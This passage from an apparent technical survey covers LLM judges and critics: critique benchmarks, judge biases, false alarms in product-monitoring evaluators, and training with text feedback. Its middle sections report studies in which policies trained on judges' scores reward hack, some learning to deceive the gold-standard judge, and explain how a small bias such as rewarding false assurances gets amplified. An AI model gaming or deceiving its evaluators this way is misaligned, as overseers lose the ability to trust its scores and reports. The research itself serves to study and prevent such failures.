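Tang and colleagues also object to how earlier benchmarks graded critiques. CriticBench, for example, counts a critique as good if it ends with the right verdict on whether an answer is correct. A critic could pass by correctly calling the catering answer from the first section wrong but blaming its layout, and a model that followed this advice would still multiply by 12.

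Tang and colleagues had people rate critiques from CriticBench to see how often this happens. The verdict was right in 81.3% of cases, but 26.0% of all critiques were low quality despite a right verdict. About 32% of the critiques with a right verdict were therefore low quality, compared with 22% of those with a wrong one. That difference may be due to chance, but a right verdict clearly did not guarantee a useful critique.

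*RealCritic* instead grades a critique by the correction that follows. A model critiques another model's solution and writes a corrected one, scoring a point if the final answer is right. Half of the 2,093 solutions are already correct, so a model that changed nothing would score about 50%. GPT-4o averaged 55.1% and o1-mini 65.6%.

This method has a weakness too. The same model writes the critique and the correction, so it may ignore the solution it was given and solve the problem itself. Tang and colleagues adjusted the prompt and added a check to discourage this. In their tests, solving the problem from scratch often worked better. GPT-4o scored 58.6% on the same questions when it answered them directly, and Qwen2.5-72B-Math scored 67.6% alone but 58.7% when correcting other models' solutions. Only o1-mini and Mistral Large did better when given a solution to critique. A score above 50%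 therefore doesn't prove that the critique helped.

### Whether better judges write better critiques

A judge's accuracy seems to predict the usefulness of its critiques only loosely. One of the more encouraging results comes from Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CompassJudger-2*, who kept the critic and the reviser separate. Three small models revised their answers to open-ended prompts, using critiques either from CompassJudger-2 or from an older judge, RISE-Judge. Both judges were 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The scores are averages over three benchmarks, on a scale of 0 to 100:

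| Model revising its answers | First answers | With RISE-Judge's critiques | With CompassJudger-2's critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.4 | 35.5 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.3 | 48.2 | 52.3 |
| InternLM3 8B | 58.6 | 56.9 | 59.5 |

CompassJudger-2 was also the more accurate judge, averaging 72.1% on four benchmarks against 61.6% for RISE-Judge, but the gap varied widely by benchmark. On RewardBench, a popular test of judges, they scored 91.0% and 88.2%. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can recognise factually correct answers, they scored 63.1% and 40.5%. A developer who looked only at RewardBench would not have expected one judge's critiques to help and the other's to do harm.

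Accuracy may not explain the difference. RISE-Judge scored 44.2% on an instruction-following test, while the Qwen model it came from scored 73.2% and CompassJudger-2 scored 74.5%. Its training as a judge had apparently damaged other abilities that a critic needs. The revision test also didn't have models revise without a critique, so some of the gains may come from having a second try.

Newer judges have produced larger gains. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B to judge answers to medical and scientific questions. When the judges picked the best of 4 answers, scores were on average 7.8 points higher than with a single answer. With 40 answers to pick from, the average gain was 17.2 points. One round of revision using the judges' feedback improved scores in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points.

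Qwen3-30B-A3B gave the more useful feedback in every comparison and also led to better answers at every beam search setting. The better scorer in this pair of judges was therefore also the better critic. Both judges had an advantage over those in JETTS because they saw a rubric for each question when they chose what the generator should improve. A separate call without the rubric then wrote the feedback. The generator never saw the rubric, so the feedback could give it outside information of the kind missing from the self-correction experiments by Huang and colleagues.

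Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, found a much weaker link in creative writing. They kept the first answer and the reviser the same and replaced a small critic with larger ones. A judge model rated the larger critics' critiques as better, but on average the revisions hardly improved. When they kept the critique the same and used a larger reviser, the revisions improved substantially.

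They also tested revision without a critique, a control that the CompassJudger-2 test lacked. Qwen3-8B's first answers scored 72.33 on a writing benchmark, and revising them this way added 0.97 points. With critiques from gpt-oss-120b the gain was 1.49, so the critiques added only about half a point. With critiques from an 8-billion-parameter model that Kim and colleagues had trained on the effect of its advice, the gain was 2.78.

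gpt-oss-120b produced the scores for that training. It could therefore judge the usefulness of critiques well enough to train a critic that outperformed it, even though its own critiques were not very useful. Judging was the easier task, because its input included the revision that each critique had led to.

A correct critique has no effect if the reviser doesn't act on it. Besides the three-way discussion, Yang and colleagues tested a pipeline in which one copy of gpt-oss-120b planned a solution, another wrote it and a third reviewed it. The reviewer's warnings pointed to a real error 86.1% of the time, compared with 64.4% for warnings in the discussion. But the pipeline changed its answer after only 33.6% of useful critiques, compared with 93.5% for the discussion, and it repaired far fewer errors. It solved 85.2% of the problems, versus 89.2% for the discussion.

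Requiring the solver to acknowledge each critique made the pipeline's results worse, while placing the critique directly in the solver's working text helped somewhat. The pipeline and the discussion differed in several ways, including who had to approve an answer, so we can't tell from this experiment why the discussion made better use of its critiques. The experiment does show that a system with a more precise reviewer can perform worse than one with a less precise reviewer.

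*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) eliminates critic errors by using programs to check answers against explicit requirements and report every remaining violation after each revision. Models that started from the same answers still differed widely in how well they revised them, and failed attempts often returned to earlier versions. Poor revisions therefore don't always result from errors in the critique.

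Accuracy on a judge benchmark is more useful for ruling critics out than for choosing among them. A model that often misses errors is unlikely to give good advice, but one that finds them may still explain them badly or give advice that the reviser can't use. Developers can test a critic's advice directly by measuring the quality of the revisions made with it, preferably by the same model that will receive the advice in practice. *EnGRICH* (2026) takes this approach with two revisers, Qwen3-32B and a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model, because comparing a critique with a reference text doesn't fully show whether a model can act on the critique.

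## What happens when a policy is trained on a judge's scores

A policy trained on a judge's scores also learns from the judge's mistakes, while a judge used for reranking can only choose among answers a generator has already written. The harm from training depends on which mistakes the judge makes consistently and whether the policy can exploit them.

### Position, length and self-preference bias

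Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured it in 21 judges by showing them pairs of answers in both orders. Each answer comes first once, so an unbiased judge should pick the first answer half the time. The bias is the distance from one half:

$$\text{position bias} = |P(\text{first answer wins}) - 0.5|.$$

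Position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Leaving ties aside, a bias of 0.192 means the judge picked one of the two positions about 69% of the time. Qwen 3 8B also gave nearly the same verdicts whenever the researchers repeated a test, so a judge can be consistent and still be biased.

Newer judges are less sensitive to the order of the answers. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) swapped the order of the answers shown to five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the models' verdicts hardly changed. But a good result on one task may not carry over to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a position bias of only 0.041 when Norman and colleagues tested it on MT-Bench. On the summary dataset used in *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model's verdict depended on the order for 908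 pairs, and in 794 of them it picked whichever summary came second.

Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a tendency to favour longer answers regardless of their quality. Norman and colleagues found almost none, with a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for every judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found a large effect in medicine. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers to every question. After the researchers controlled for which model wrote the answer, doubling its length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. Some of this advantage may be deserved, because completeness was one of the criteria and a longer answer can cover more.

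The same experiment measured self-preference bias, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of closely related models. A high rank for one's own answer does not prove bias, since the answer may really be the best. Ansari and colleagues therefore compared ranks that different judges gave to the same answer:

$$\text{bias} = (\text{average rank from the other seven judges}) - (\text{rank from the model that wrote it}).$$

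If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is 1. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias was smallest for Qwen3.8-27B, at 0.32, and largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but its bias was only 0.97 because the other judges also ranked its answers highly.

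The judges did not know who had written each answer, so they must have responded to something in the text. Showing them the names slightly reduced the average bias, from 1.24 to 1.15 on a sample of 200 questions. Removing the rubric also made little difference. The judges may have favored a familiar style, or a model with a mistaken belief about a treatment may have repeated it as an author and approved of it as a judge. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so it's unclear whether the models' scores for their own answers were more accurate than the other judges' scores. The size of the bias is also contested. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of measured self-preference comes from judges being unsure about hard questions.

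*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, November 2026), a robot-control study, found no sign of self-preference. GPT-6 Astra controlled robots and stated the intended result of each action. People then labelled 400 of these actions, of which 264 had failed. GPT-6 Astra passed only 19 (7.2%) of its own failed actions when it reviewed them, while four other proprietary models passed between 71 and 81.

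GPT-6 Astra was clearly not lenient towards itself, but it may be a strict critic in general. It judged 79.25% of the 400 actions correctly, barely more than the 78.25% for Claude Fable 5.2, which had passed 75 of the failures. GPT-6 Astra must therefore have made more mistakes of other kinds, such as rejecting actions that had succeeded (64, against 12 for Claude Fable 5.2). All the actions were GPT-6 Astra's own, so the test can't show whether it would be even stricter with another model's. Judging whether a gripper is holding a cup is also less a matter of taste than judging which medical answer is best.

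### What errors cost when a judge only measures

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses judges to monitor its products. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 of these judges, each of which looks for one kind of failure, such as a false claim or excessive praise. When a judge flags an answer, an analyst may investigate and decide whether to change the product.

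Most flags were false alarms. On a benchmark of 2,482 synthetic cases, the evaluators raised 4,002 flags, and only 24 were real failures, a precision of 0.6%. In six months of regular use, they reported 140,000 failures, and a second judge did not confirm 94% of them. Once, the share of answers that passed the factual accuracy check fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The team investigated before finding that the products were fine and that the vendor had upgraded the judge model.

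Even a fairly accurate judge raises many false alarms when failures are rare. If one answer in 1,000 has a serious fault, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of good answers will raise about ten false alarms for every real failure.

MagicSchool started running most evaluators several times on each answer and raising a flag only if every run found a failure. It also chose the judge model separately for each evaluator and rewrote many rubrics to count only clear and serious problems. After these changes, the evaluators raised 88 flags on the same benchmark, and 43 were real, so precision rose to 48.9%. They also caught all 570 cases in a separate set of obvious failures.

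These figures probably make the new system look better than it is. The team had tuned the evaluators on the same benchmark, and it checked the old flags partly with fixed rules but the new ones entirely by hand. The obvious failures are also a poor guide to how many subtle ones the evaluators now miss.

Repeating a judgment only removes errors that vary from one run to the next. If a judge has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly failing a good answer, and each run is independent, it will fail that answer on all three of three runs only once in 1,000 times. But if it fails the answer every time because it misreads the rubric, extra runs don't help. At MagicSchool, such constant errors wasted analysts' time but did not alter the models that wrote the answers, whereas in training they alter the policy.

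### An experiment with a known gold standard

AI laboratories already train models on judges' scores and rankings. Anthropic has used rankings by Claude, and OpenAI has used reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, as judges in safety training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), by Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, describes OpenAI's work, on deliberative alignment (2024), as a success. Reasoning models do well on tests of judges, but Liu and colleagues wanted to know what happens to a policy trained on these models' scores.

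It is normally hard to tell whether a policy's reward is rising because its answers are better or because it is exploiting the judge. To distinguish the two, the researchers used gpt-oss-120b as the "gold standard", treating its scores from 0 to 9 as correct by definition. They trained smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, as judges on about 164,000 examples that the gold standard had scored. They then trained policies on the small judges' scores and had the gold standard score the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts. If the small judge's scores rise while the gold standard's fall, the policy is reward hacking, meaning that it gains reward by exploiting flaws in how the judge measures quality.

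Some of the small judges gave a score without reasoning first. The reasoning judges, which had up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold standard's written reasoning as well as its scores. They then went through reinforcement learning with a reward for scores close to the gold standard's, but this mainly reduced badly formatted output.

The policies' reward was the expected score, the same probability-weighted average that Lee and colleagues had used in their direct version of RLAIF. It can separate answers that would otherwise tie. Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 0.6 to a score of 8 for each of two answers. It puts the remaining 0.4 on a score of 9 for one answer and 7 for the other, so the expected scores are 8.4 and 7.6. If the reward were only the most likely score, both answers would get 8, and the difference between them would not affect the GRPO update.

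The researchers trained policies from three small models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. They used GRPO for up to 1,200 steps and sampled eight answers to each prompt.

### Good judges on paper, bad judges in training

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up reward hacking. Most eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained on, while their gold-standard scores rose at first and then collapsed. Larger judges generally allowed a higher peak and delayed the collapse, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it.

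Reasoning judges with 4 or 8 billion parameters only seemed to solve the problem. The policies trained on their scores learned to get high scores from the gold standard by deceiving it. The gold standard's scores rose slowly at first, then much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps. The deception also worked on other judges. One policy won about 90% of its comparisons in the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 was the judge.

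Agreement with the gold standard on a fixed test set did not predict which judges would lead to a collapse. The table gives this agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance and equals 100 for a perfect match:

| Judge | Agreement with the gold standard | Policies' final scores from the gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, learned the gold standard's reasoning | 85.94 | High |
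| 8B, reasoning learned only by reinforcement | 85.99 | Low |
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.82 | Low |
| 8B, learned the gold standard's reasoning | 89.34 | High |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Low |

The judges in the first two rows agreed with the gold standard almost equally well but had opposite effects in training. The judge with the highest agreement of all still led to reward hacking. A developer who wanted a policy that satisfied the gold standard would have chosen the wrong judge by comparing them only on the test set.

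That judge used rubrics that the gold standard had written for each prompt. The rubrics raised the agreement of a 14-billion-parameter model with no training as a judge from 41.73 to 60.90. Once the model had been trained as a judge, they added only about two points, and they did not stop the policies from exploiting the judge. A judge with a rubric can still be wrong about whether an answer meets it.

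The length of the judge's reasoning also mattered. The 8-billion-parameter judge in the table wrote about 980 tokens before each score. Versions that had learned to write about 200 or 43 tokens were less effective, and reward hacking was worst with the shortest reasoning.

Liu and colleagues also tried judges that compare answers in pairs. Each answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. A non-reasoning judge again led to reward hacking, even though it agreed with 90% of the gold standard's choices on the test set. On the same hardware, training took about six times as long as with single scores, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size.

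### Why optimisation enlarges a small error

Suppose a judge adds 0.2 points to a recipe's score if it ends by assuring the cook that the quantities are correct, whether or not they are. When the judge compares two finished models, 0.2 points will rarely change which one scores higher. In training, the same bonus rewards the policy for including that assurance more often.

If 1% of the policy's answers contain the sentence before training, and each update multiplies the odds of writing it by 1.01, the sentence appears in 2.7% of answers after 100 updates, 59% after 500, and more than 99% after 1,000. The judge's error stays at 0.2 points throughout. Real updates vary in size, but they will keep making the sentence more common as long as it earns a bonus. If the error were random, with the judge adding 0.2 points to some of these answers and subtracting 0.2 from others, the updates would roughly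 cancel out.

GRPO exaggerates small differences in score, which can make the problem worse as the policy improves. If four good answers score 8.0, 8.0, 8.2 and 8.2, and only the bonus separates them, their advantages are the same as for scores of 4, 4, 8 and 8. The update then reinforces a meaningless sentence as strongly as it would a four-point improvement. Expected scores add to this risk because even a slight change in the judge's probabilities changes the reward.

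The policy may learn to write a whole paragraph of assurances instead of one sentence, and to leave out useful content if the omission barely lowers the judge's score. In Constitutional AI, too much training similarly led the assistant to fill its answers with stock phrases of sympathy.

This also explains how a judge can do well on a test set and badly in training. Liu and colleagues took their test answers from a pool of ordinary models, which had not been trained to raise the judge's scores. If only one test answer in 1,000 has a feature that the judge badly overrates, the mistake barely affects the judge's measured agreement. But training on the judge's scores rewards that feature, so most of the policy's answers may come to have it, and the judge will then be wrong about nearly all of them.

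Length bias and self-preference bias are more dangerous in training than position bias, even for a judge whose position bias looks worse on a benchmark. A policy can learn to write longer answers and imitate the judge's style, but it can't control where its answer appears in a comparison. If the order is random, position bias mostly adds noise.

### Remedies and their limits

A common remedy for position bias is to run each comparison twice, with the answers swapped, and average the results. *OSCAR* (2026) shows that this can make a biased judge seem less sensitive to quality than it is. If a judge picks the second answer unless the first is much better, its two verdicts on answers of similar quality will cancel out to a tie, even if it would have picked the better one without the bias. *OSCAR* instead estimates the effect of position separately for each judge.

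Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families to reduce self-preference. A policy would then have to score well with several judges that have different preferences. But models from different companies can all favour long answers, and averaging their scores doesn't remove a bias they share. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, so using judges from different developers doesn't guarantee independent judgments.

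Penalizing a policy for moving too far from the original model is a standard way to limit reward hacking. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, this penalty did not stop policies from exploiting non-reasoning judges. They also changed the gold standard's instructions in several ways, but it was still deceived. They suggest training judges on answers that exploit them, updating the prompts and rubrics during training, and combining several judges. These changes are meant to make the judge harder to exploit, but the study did not test them.

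Another approach is to teach judges to give better reasons for their verdicts. Developers often train judges with reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct verdict, so every token of a judge's reasoning gets the same credit. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead coaches the judge with written feedback. Human annotators explain in a sentence or two why one answer is better than another. The judge compares the two answers without seeing this explanation, while a copy of the judge that has the explanation in its prompt serves as the teacher. Training lowers the reverse KL divergence between the judge and this teacher.

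Much of what the judge learns this way is which criteria to apply. In a sample of judgments, the passages that named and defined criteria accounted for 16.7% of the tokens but 44.4% of the total divergence. In one example, the judge was about to list originality as a criterion for a story. The annotator had cared about whether the details could be verified, so the teacher shifted probability towards words such as "correctness" and "fidelity".

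Hong and colleagues got their best results by training on only 30% of the token positions in each judgment. They left out the positions where the explanation had most increased the teacher's certainty about the next token. They believe training on those positions makes the judge memorise a particular word for a criterion, while training on the others preserves several reasonable alternatives. Judges trained this way did use a wider range of criteria.

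The researchers compared this method with reinforcement learning on verdicts alone, using a Qwen3 judge with 30 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 74.1% to 80.5% on chat and from 71.8% to 79.2% on factuality. On maths, where the right criterion is usually obvious, the method matched verdict-only training on one benchmark and scored about three points lower on another.

No policy was trained on these judges. Instead, in a test that required less compute, each judge picked the best of eight pieces of creative writing, and Claude Sonnet 5 compared its picks with reference answers. The picks of the judge that had learned from explanations won 63.2% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the judge that had learned only from verdicts.

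This is encouraging, but all eight pieces came from a model that had never trained against the judge. Liu and colleagues found that a judge can do well on ordinary answers and still fail once a policy adapts to it. The method also needs annotators who name the deciding reason, because a generic comment gives the teacher little to pass on.

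## Text feedback against scalar reward on the same tasks

Even an accurate judge gives a policy only a number to learn from. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on the same tasks with and without written critiques to test whether critiques teach it more. In their setting, called reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF), a critic comments on the policy's answers during training but is absent once people use the model. The critiques are therefore worth collecting only if they improve the model's first answer.

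### Why two-turn training mostly improves the second answer

Given a prompt $x$, the policy $\pi$ writes a first answer $y_1$, and the critic writes a critique of it. The policy then receives a new prompt $x'$, which contains $x$, $y_1$ and the critique, and writes a second answer $y_2$. A reward $R$ scores both answers on how well they answer $x$.

The simplest approach is to apply GRPO to the whole exchange and maximise the total reward, $R(x, y_1) + R(x, y_2)$. In use, however, only the expected reward of the first answer counts:

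$$J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x, y)\big].$$

The update for the second answer changes its probability given $x'$, the prompt that includes the critique. In the catering example, the policy learns to write 12.5 when its prompt contains a paragraph giving the factor as 12.5. Its probability of writing 12.5 without that paragraph changes only if the training happens to generalize. Scores alone still train the first answer, and a wrong first answer can get credit when the critique leads to a correct second one, because the total includes both rewards. Song and colleagues point out that this objective would still make sense if meaningless text replaced the critique.

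The results on Knights and Knaves fit this explanation. In these puzzles, some people always tell the truth and others always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who. After two-turn GRPO, the policy's accuracy was 0.636 on second answers but only 0.352 on first answers. Ordinary GRPO, with one turn and no critiques, reached 0.373.

### Training the first answer on the second

The first of two new methods, self-distillation, uses the second answer as a training example for the original prompt. The policy serves as its own teacher because it usually writes better answers after reading a critique. It is instructed to write the second answer as a fresh solution that doesn't mention the critique, so it also makes sense as a first answer.

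The difficulty is that second answers come from $\pi(\cdot \mid x')$, while $J$ is an average over answers from $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$. Weighting each second answer by the ratio of the two probabilities corrects for this exactly:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_2 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x')}\left[\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x')}\, R(x, y_2)\right] = J.$$

If the policy writes a certain answer with probability 0.9 after the critique and 0.2 without it, that answer is 4.5 times as common among the second answers as it would be without the critique. Weighting it by 0.2/0.9 corrects for this, so in principle, training could improve $J$ directly from second answers.

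In practice, the weights are unusable for long answers, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. On AIME problems, the typical ratio between the two probabilities was about 1.14 per token, which compounds to more than $10^{61}$ over a whole answer. Training stayed unstable even when the researchers capped the ratios. They therefore left the weights out, and the update follows

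$$\mathbb{E}_{y_2 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x')}\big[A(y_2)\, \nabla \log \pi(y_2 \mid x)\big],$$

where $A$ is the advantage of the second answer. The probability in this formula depends on $x$ and not on $x'$, so a good second answer becomes more likely as a response to the prompt alone. The price is a bias. The update no longer follows $J$ exactly, and it pulls the policy towards answers that only the critique made likely.

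Fine-tuning on successful refinements, as Scheurer and colleagues did, is the special case where $A$ is 1 for a correct second answer and 0 for a wrong one. The policy then learns nothing from wrong second answers, and this version did worse in tests. Self-distillation also differs from the feedback-conditioned teacher described earlier, which rates each token of the first answer without writing a new one.

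The full method adds this update to two-turn GRPO, so the policy also gets better at using critiques. Critiques did not help the untrained policy on Shortest Path, a puzzle about crossing a grid with obstacles, where its accuracy was 0.034 both before and after it read one.

### Which average to subtract

GRPO would normally compute the advantage by subtracting the average reward of the second answers. This fails when the critiques work well, because GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all the same. For a success rate $p$ and a group of $N$ answers, the probability that all the rewards are the same is

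$$p^N + (1-p)^N.$$

With a success rate of 90% and eight answers per group, about 43% of groups ($0.9^8 + 0.1^8$) provide no update because their answers all succeed or all fail. At a success rate of 99%, this rises to 92%. The first answer therefore gets less training signal as the critiques lead to correct answers more reliably.

Song and colleagues instead subtract the average reward of the first answers:

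$$A_i = R(x, y_{2,i}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(x, y_{1,j}).$$

Suppose two of eight first answers are correct, and all eight second answers are. Subtracting the second-turn average reward would give every second answer an advantage of zero, but subtracting the first-turn average gives each of them 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If training later raises the first answers to six out of eight correct, the advantage falls to 0.25, and it reaches zero only when all eight are correct. A group in which all the answers are wrong in both turns still provides no training signal.

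Another option is to compare each second answer only with the first answer it replaced. This would usually make the updates noisier, and when both answers were right, the advantage would be zero even if the other seven first answers were wrong.

Song and colleagues prove that subtracting the first-turn average leaves the expected update unchanged. The proof relies on the probability weights, which the final method omits, so the evidence for using the first-turn average without them is experimental. In their experiments, the first-turn average did better than the other average on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

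### Predicting the critique

The second method keeps two-turn GRPO and adds a different task. The policy sees the prompt and its own first answer, and learns to write the critic's critique $c$. The additional loss is

$$-\log \pi(c \mid x, y_1),$$

with a short instruction that asks for a critique. Each token of the critique is a training target, so even a group in which every answer failed gives the policy something to learn.

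Learning to predict critiques may also improve a model's answers, because the same weights produce both. A policy that learns to predict the criticism "this argument is circular" may develop internal features that also help it avoid circular arguments. Song and colleagues offer a theoretical version of this idea. With a success rate of $\varepsilon$, learning from scores takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ answers to estimate even one component of the update reliably. One of their puzzles, Binary Matrix, had an initial success rate of 0.001, which implies about 1,000 answers. The few successes may also affect only some of the model's features. If critiques vary enough, predicting them changes features that scores barely affect.

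The theory covers a simplified model early in training and assumes that the critiques are varied enough. It proves that the features change, but not that the answers improve.

A policy trained this way can also critique its own answers at test time. Song and colleagues let it revise for up to five rounds, and its answers improved more than those of a policy trained by two-turn GRPO, though the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

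### Results on puzzles, maths and writing

The learner was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and the critic was a Qwen3 model with 235 billion. All scores in the table are for first answers without a critique. The writing scores are on a scale of 1 to 10, and the others are the proportion of correct answers. DAPO and DeepMath are sets of training problems.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO, one turn | GRPO, two turns | Self-distillation | Critique prediction |
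|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 0.376 | 0.558 | 0.578 | 0.598 | 0.636 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

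Two-turn GRPO is a fairer baseline than GRPO without critiques because, like the two new methods, it had critiques and second attempts. On the Knights and Knaves and Shortest Path tasks, it did no better than GRPO without critiques, while both new methods more than doubled its accuracy. On these tasks, the learner gained little from critiques until the training objective connected them to the first answer.

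Binary Matrix is an exception. The solver has to find the distance from every cell of a small grid of ones and zeros to the nearest zero. Two-turn GRPO raised first-answer accuracy to 0.950, and the new methods added less than 0.03 to that, or about five of the 200 test puzzles. The same short procedure solves every grid, so a policy that learned it while writing second answers may have easily used it for first answers too.

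The gains in maths were much smaller. With DAPO training, the scores of 0.548 and 0.567 correspond to about 11 and 20 more correct answers out of 500 than with one-turn GRPO. Song and colleagues suggest that critiques help more when the test closely resembles the training tasks, as it did for the puzzles and LitBench.

The LitBench scores need more caution because they come from a judge model. Feedback Descent, which rewrites the prompt without changing the weights, reached 8.25 on LitBench, more than either version of GRPO. But it scored 5.30, below the untrained learner, on WritingBench, which covers many kinds of writing and has a rubric for each prompt. A high LitBench score may therefore partly reflect a style that the judge scores highly. Self-distillation also did best on WritingBench, but critique prediction beat two-turn GRPO by only 0.10.

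### Replacing the critique with a verdict

A second attempt may help whatever the critique contains. To test this, Song and colleagues replaced each critique with one sentence telling the learner whether its previous answer was correct. On both Knights and Knaves and maths, self-distillation worked better with full critiques than with these single sentences, for both first and second answers.

Two-turn GRPO also generally did better with critiques, except on first answers to Knights and Knaves, where the type of feedback made little difference. This makes sense if the content of a critique can hardly influence the first answer under two-turn GRPO.

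### Whether the critic gave away the solutions

Removing the critique removes both the explanation of the error and any part of the solution that the critic supplied. Because the critic is almost 30 times the size of the learner, some of the gain may come from the larger model's knowledge.

The critic saw only the problem and the learner's answer, with no reference solution. It was instructed to analyse the answer step by step, identify mistakes, give concrete hints in under 200 words and end with a verdict. It was not forbidden to reveal the solution, and published examples show that it sometimes did. In one Shortest Path puzzle, the learner wrongly concluded that no route existed. The critique listed every cell on a route to the destination, and the learner's second answer followed that route. In a maths problem, the learner used the right method but got the final addition wrong, and the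 critique gave the problem's correct answer, 56,841.

In a Knights and Knaves example, the learner's second answer was correct, but it may have been a guess. The critique objected that the learner had assumed one person was truthful without proof, and recommended testing assumptions for contradictions. It did not say who was lying. The learner described testing for contradictions but never did it. Self-distillation would still have reinforced the whole response.

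When a critique contains the solution, training on the second answer is close to ordinary distillation from the larger model. This can still be useful, but the natural baseline would then be a learner trained directly on the larger model's own solutions, which Song and colleagues did not include. Two-turn GRPO can't replace that baseline because, although it had access to the same information, its objective did not train the first answer on it.

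### Critique-GRPO

Experiments on two related methods provide better evidence on this question because they also include weaker critics. *Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) began with the maths problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still failed in all four attempts after GRPO training, which made up 29% of the training set. The model solved 7.1% of these problems after being told that its answer was incorrect, 6.9% when it was also given the correct final answer, and 55.4% when it was given step-by-step critiques. Revealing the final answer therefore can't explain the benefit of critiques in this test, though revealing corrected steps still might.

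Critique-GRPO generates refinements only when every first answer to a prompt is wrong, a case in which scores alone would provide no update. It then adds some of them to the group, choosing correct ones first. With seven wrong answers and one correct refinement, the average reward is 1/8. This version of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the refinement has an advantage of 7/8 and each wrong answer has −1/8. As in self-distillation, the update changes the probability of the refinement given the original prompt. It also gives extra weight to tokens in the refinement that have low probability under the policy.

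The researchers trained the Qwen2.5 model on 4,000 maths problems and averaged its accuracy over eight maths, science and general benchmarks:

| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.18% |
| GRPO without the division | 42.66% |
| Critique-GRPO, told only "incorrect" | 44.62% |
| Critique-GRPO, also given the correct answer | 45.30% |
| Critique-GRPO, full critiques | 47.08% |

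Full critiques raised scores by about 2.5 points more than a bare verdict did, but the details of the update mattered at least as much. When Zhang and colleagues introduced the parts of their method one at a time, refinements based on critiques added 0.6 points, choosing better refinements added 0.7, and giving extra weight to unlikely tokens added 3.1. That weight applies only to refinements, so its gain depends on having them.

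Most of the average improvement also comes from one small test. On 40 problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 40.0% with the better version of GRPO to 62.5% with full critiques. The nine additional correct answers account for 2.8 of the 4.4 points.

Critique-GRPO worked without a larger critic. It averaged 47.98% with critiques from a 7-billion-parameter model trained to critique maths and 47.08% with critiques from GPT-4o. Qwen3-8B, a newer learner, reached 68.13% with its own critiques and 68.26% with an external critic's, compared with 63.75% for GRPO. Self-critiques can't transfer knowledge from a stronger model, so Qwen3-8B's gain from them is good evidence that critiques have some value of their own.

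### MulFeRL and weaker critics

In *MulFeRL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the critic's quality mattered more. Their method also uses the critic only after all eight answers to a prompt have failed. The critic describes the main mistake and suggests steps to fix it, under instructions not to reveal the final answer. The policy then writes eight new answers, and if these also fail, the process repeats once more.

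If some but not all of the eight new answers are correct, MulFeRL applies GRPO to them. If all eight are correct, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from, the same problem that Song and colleagues solved with the first-turn average. MulFeRL instead pairs each correct answer with a wrong one from the previous turn and trains the policy to raise the probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one. Removing this comparison across turns lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 78.72% to 76.12%.

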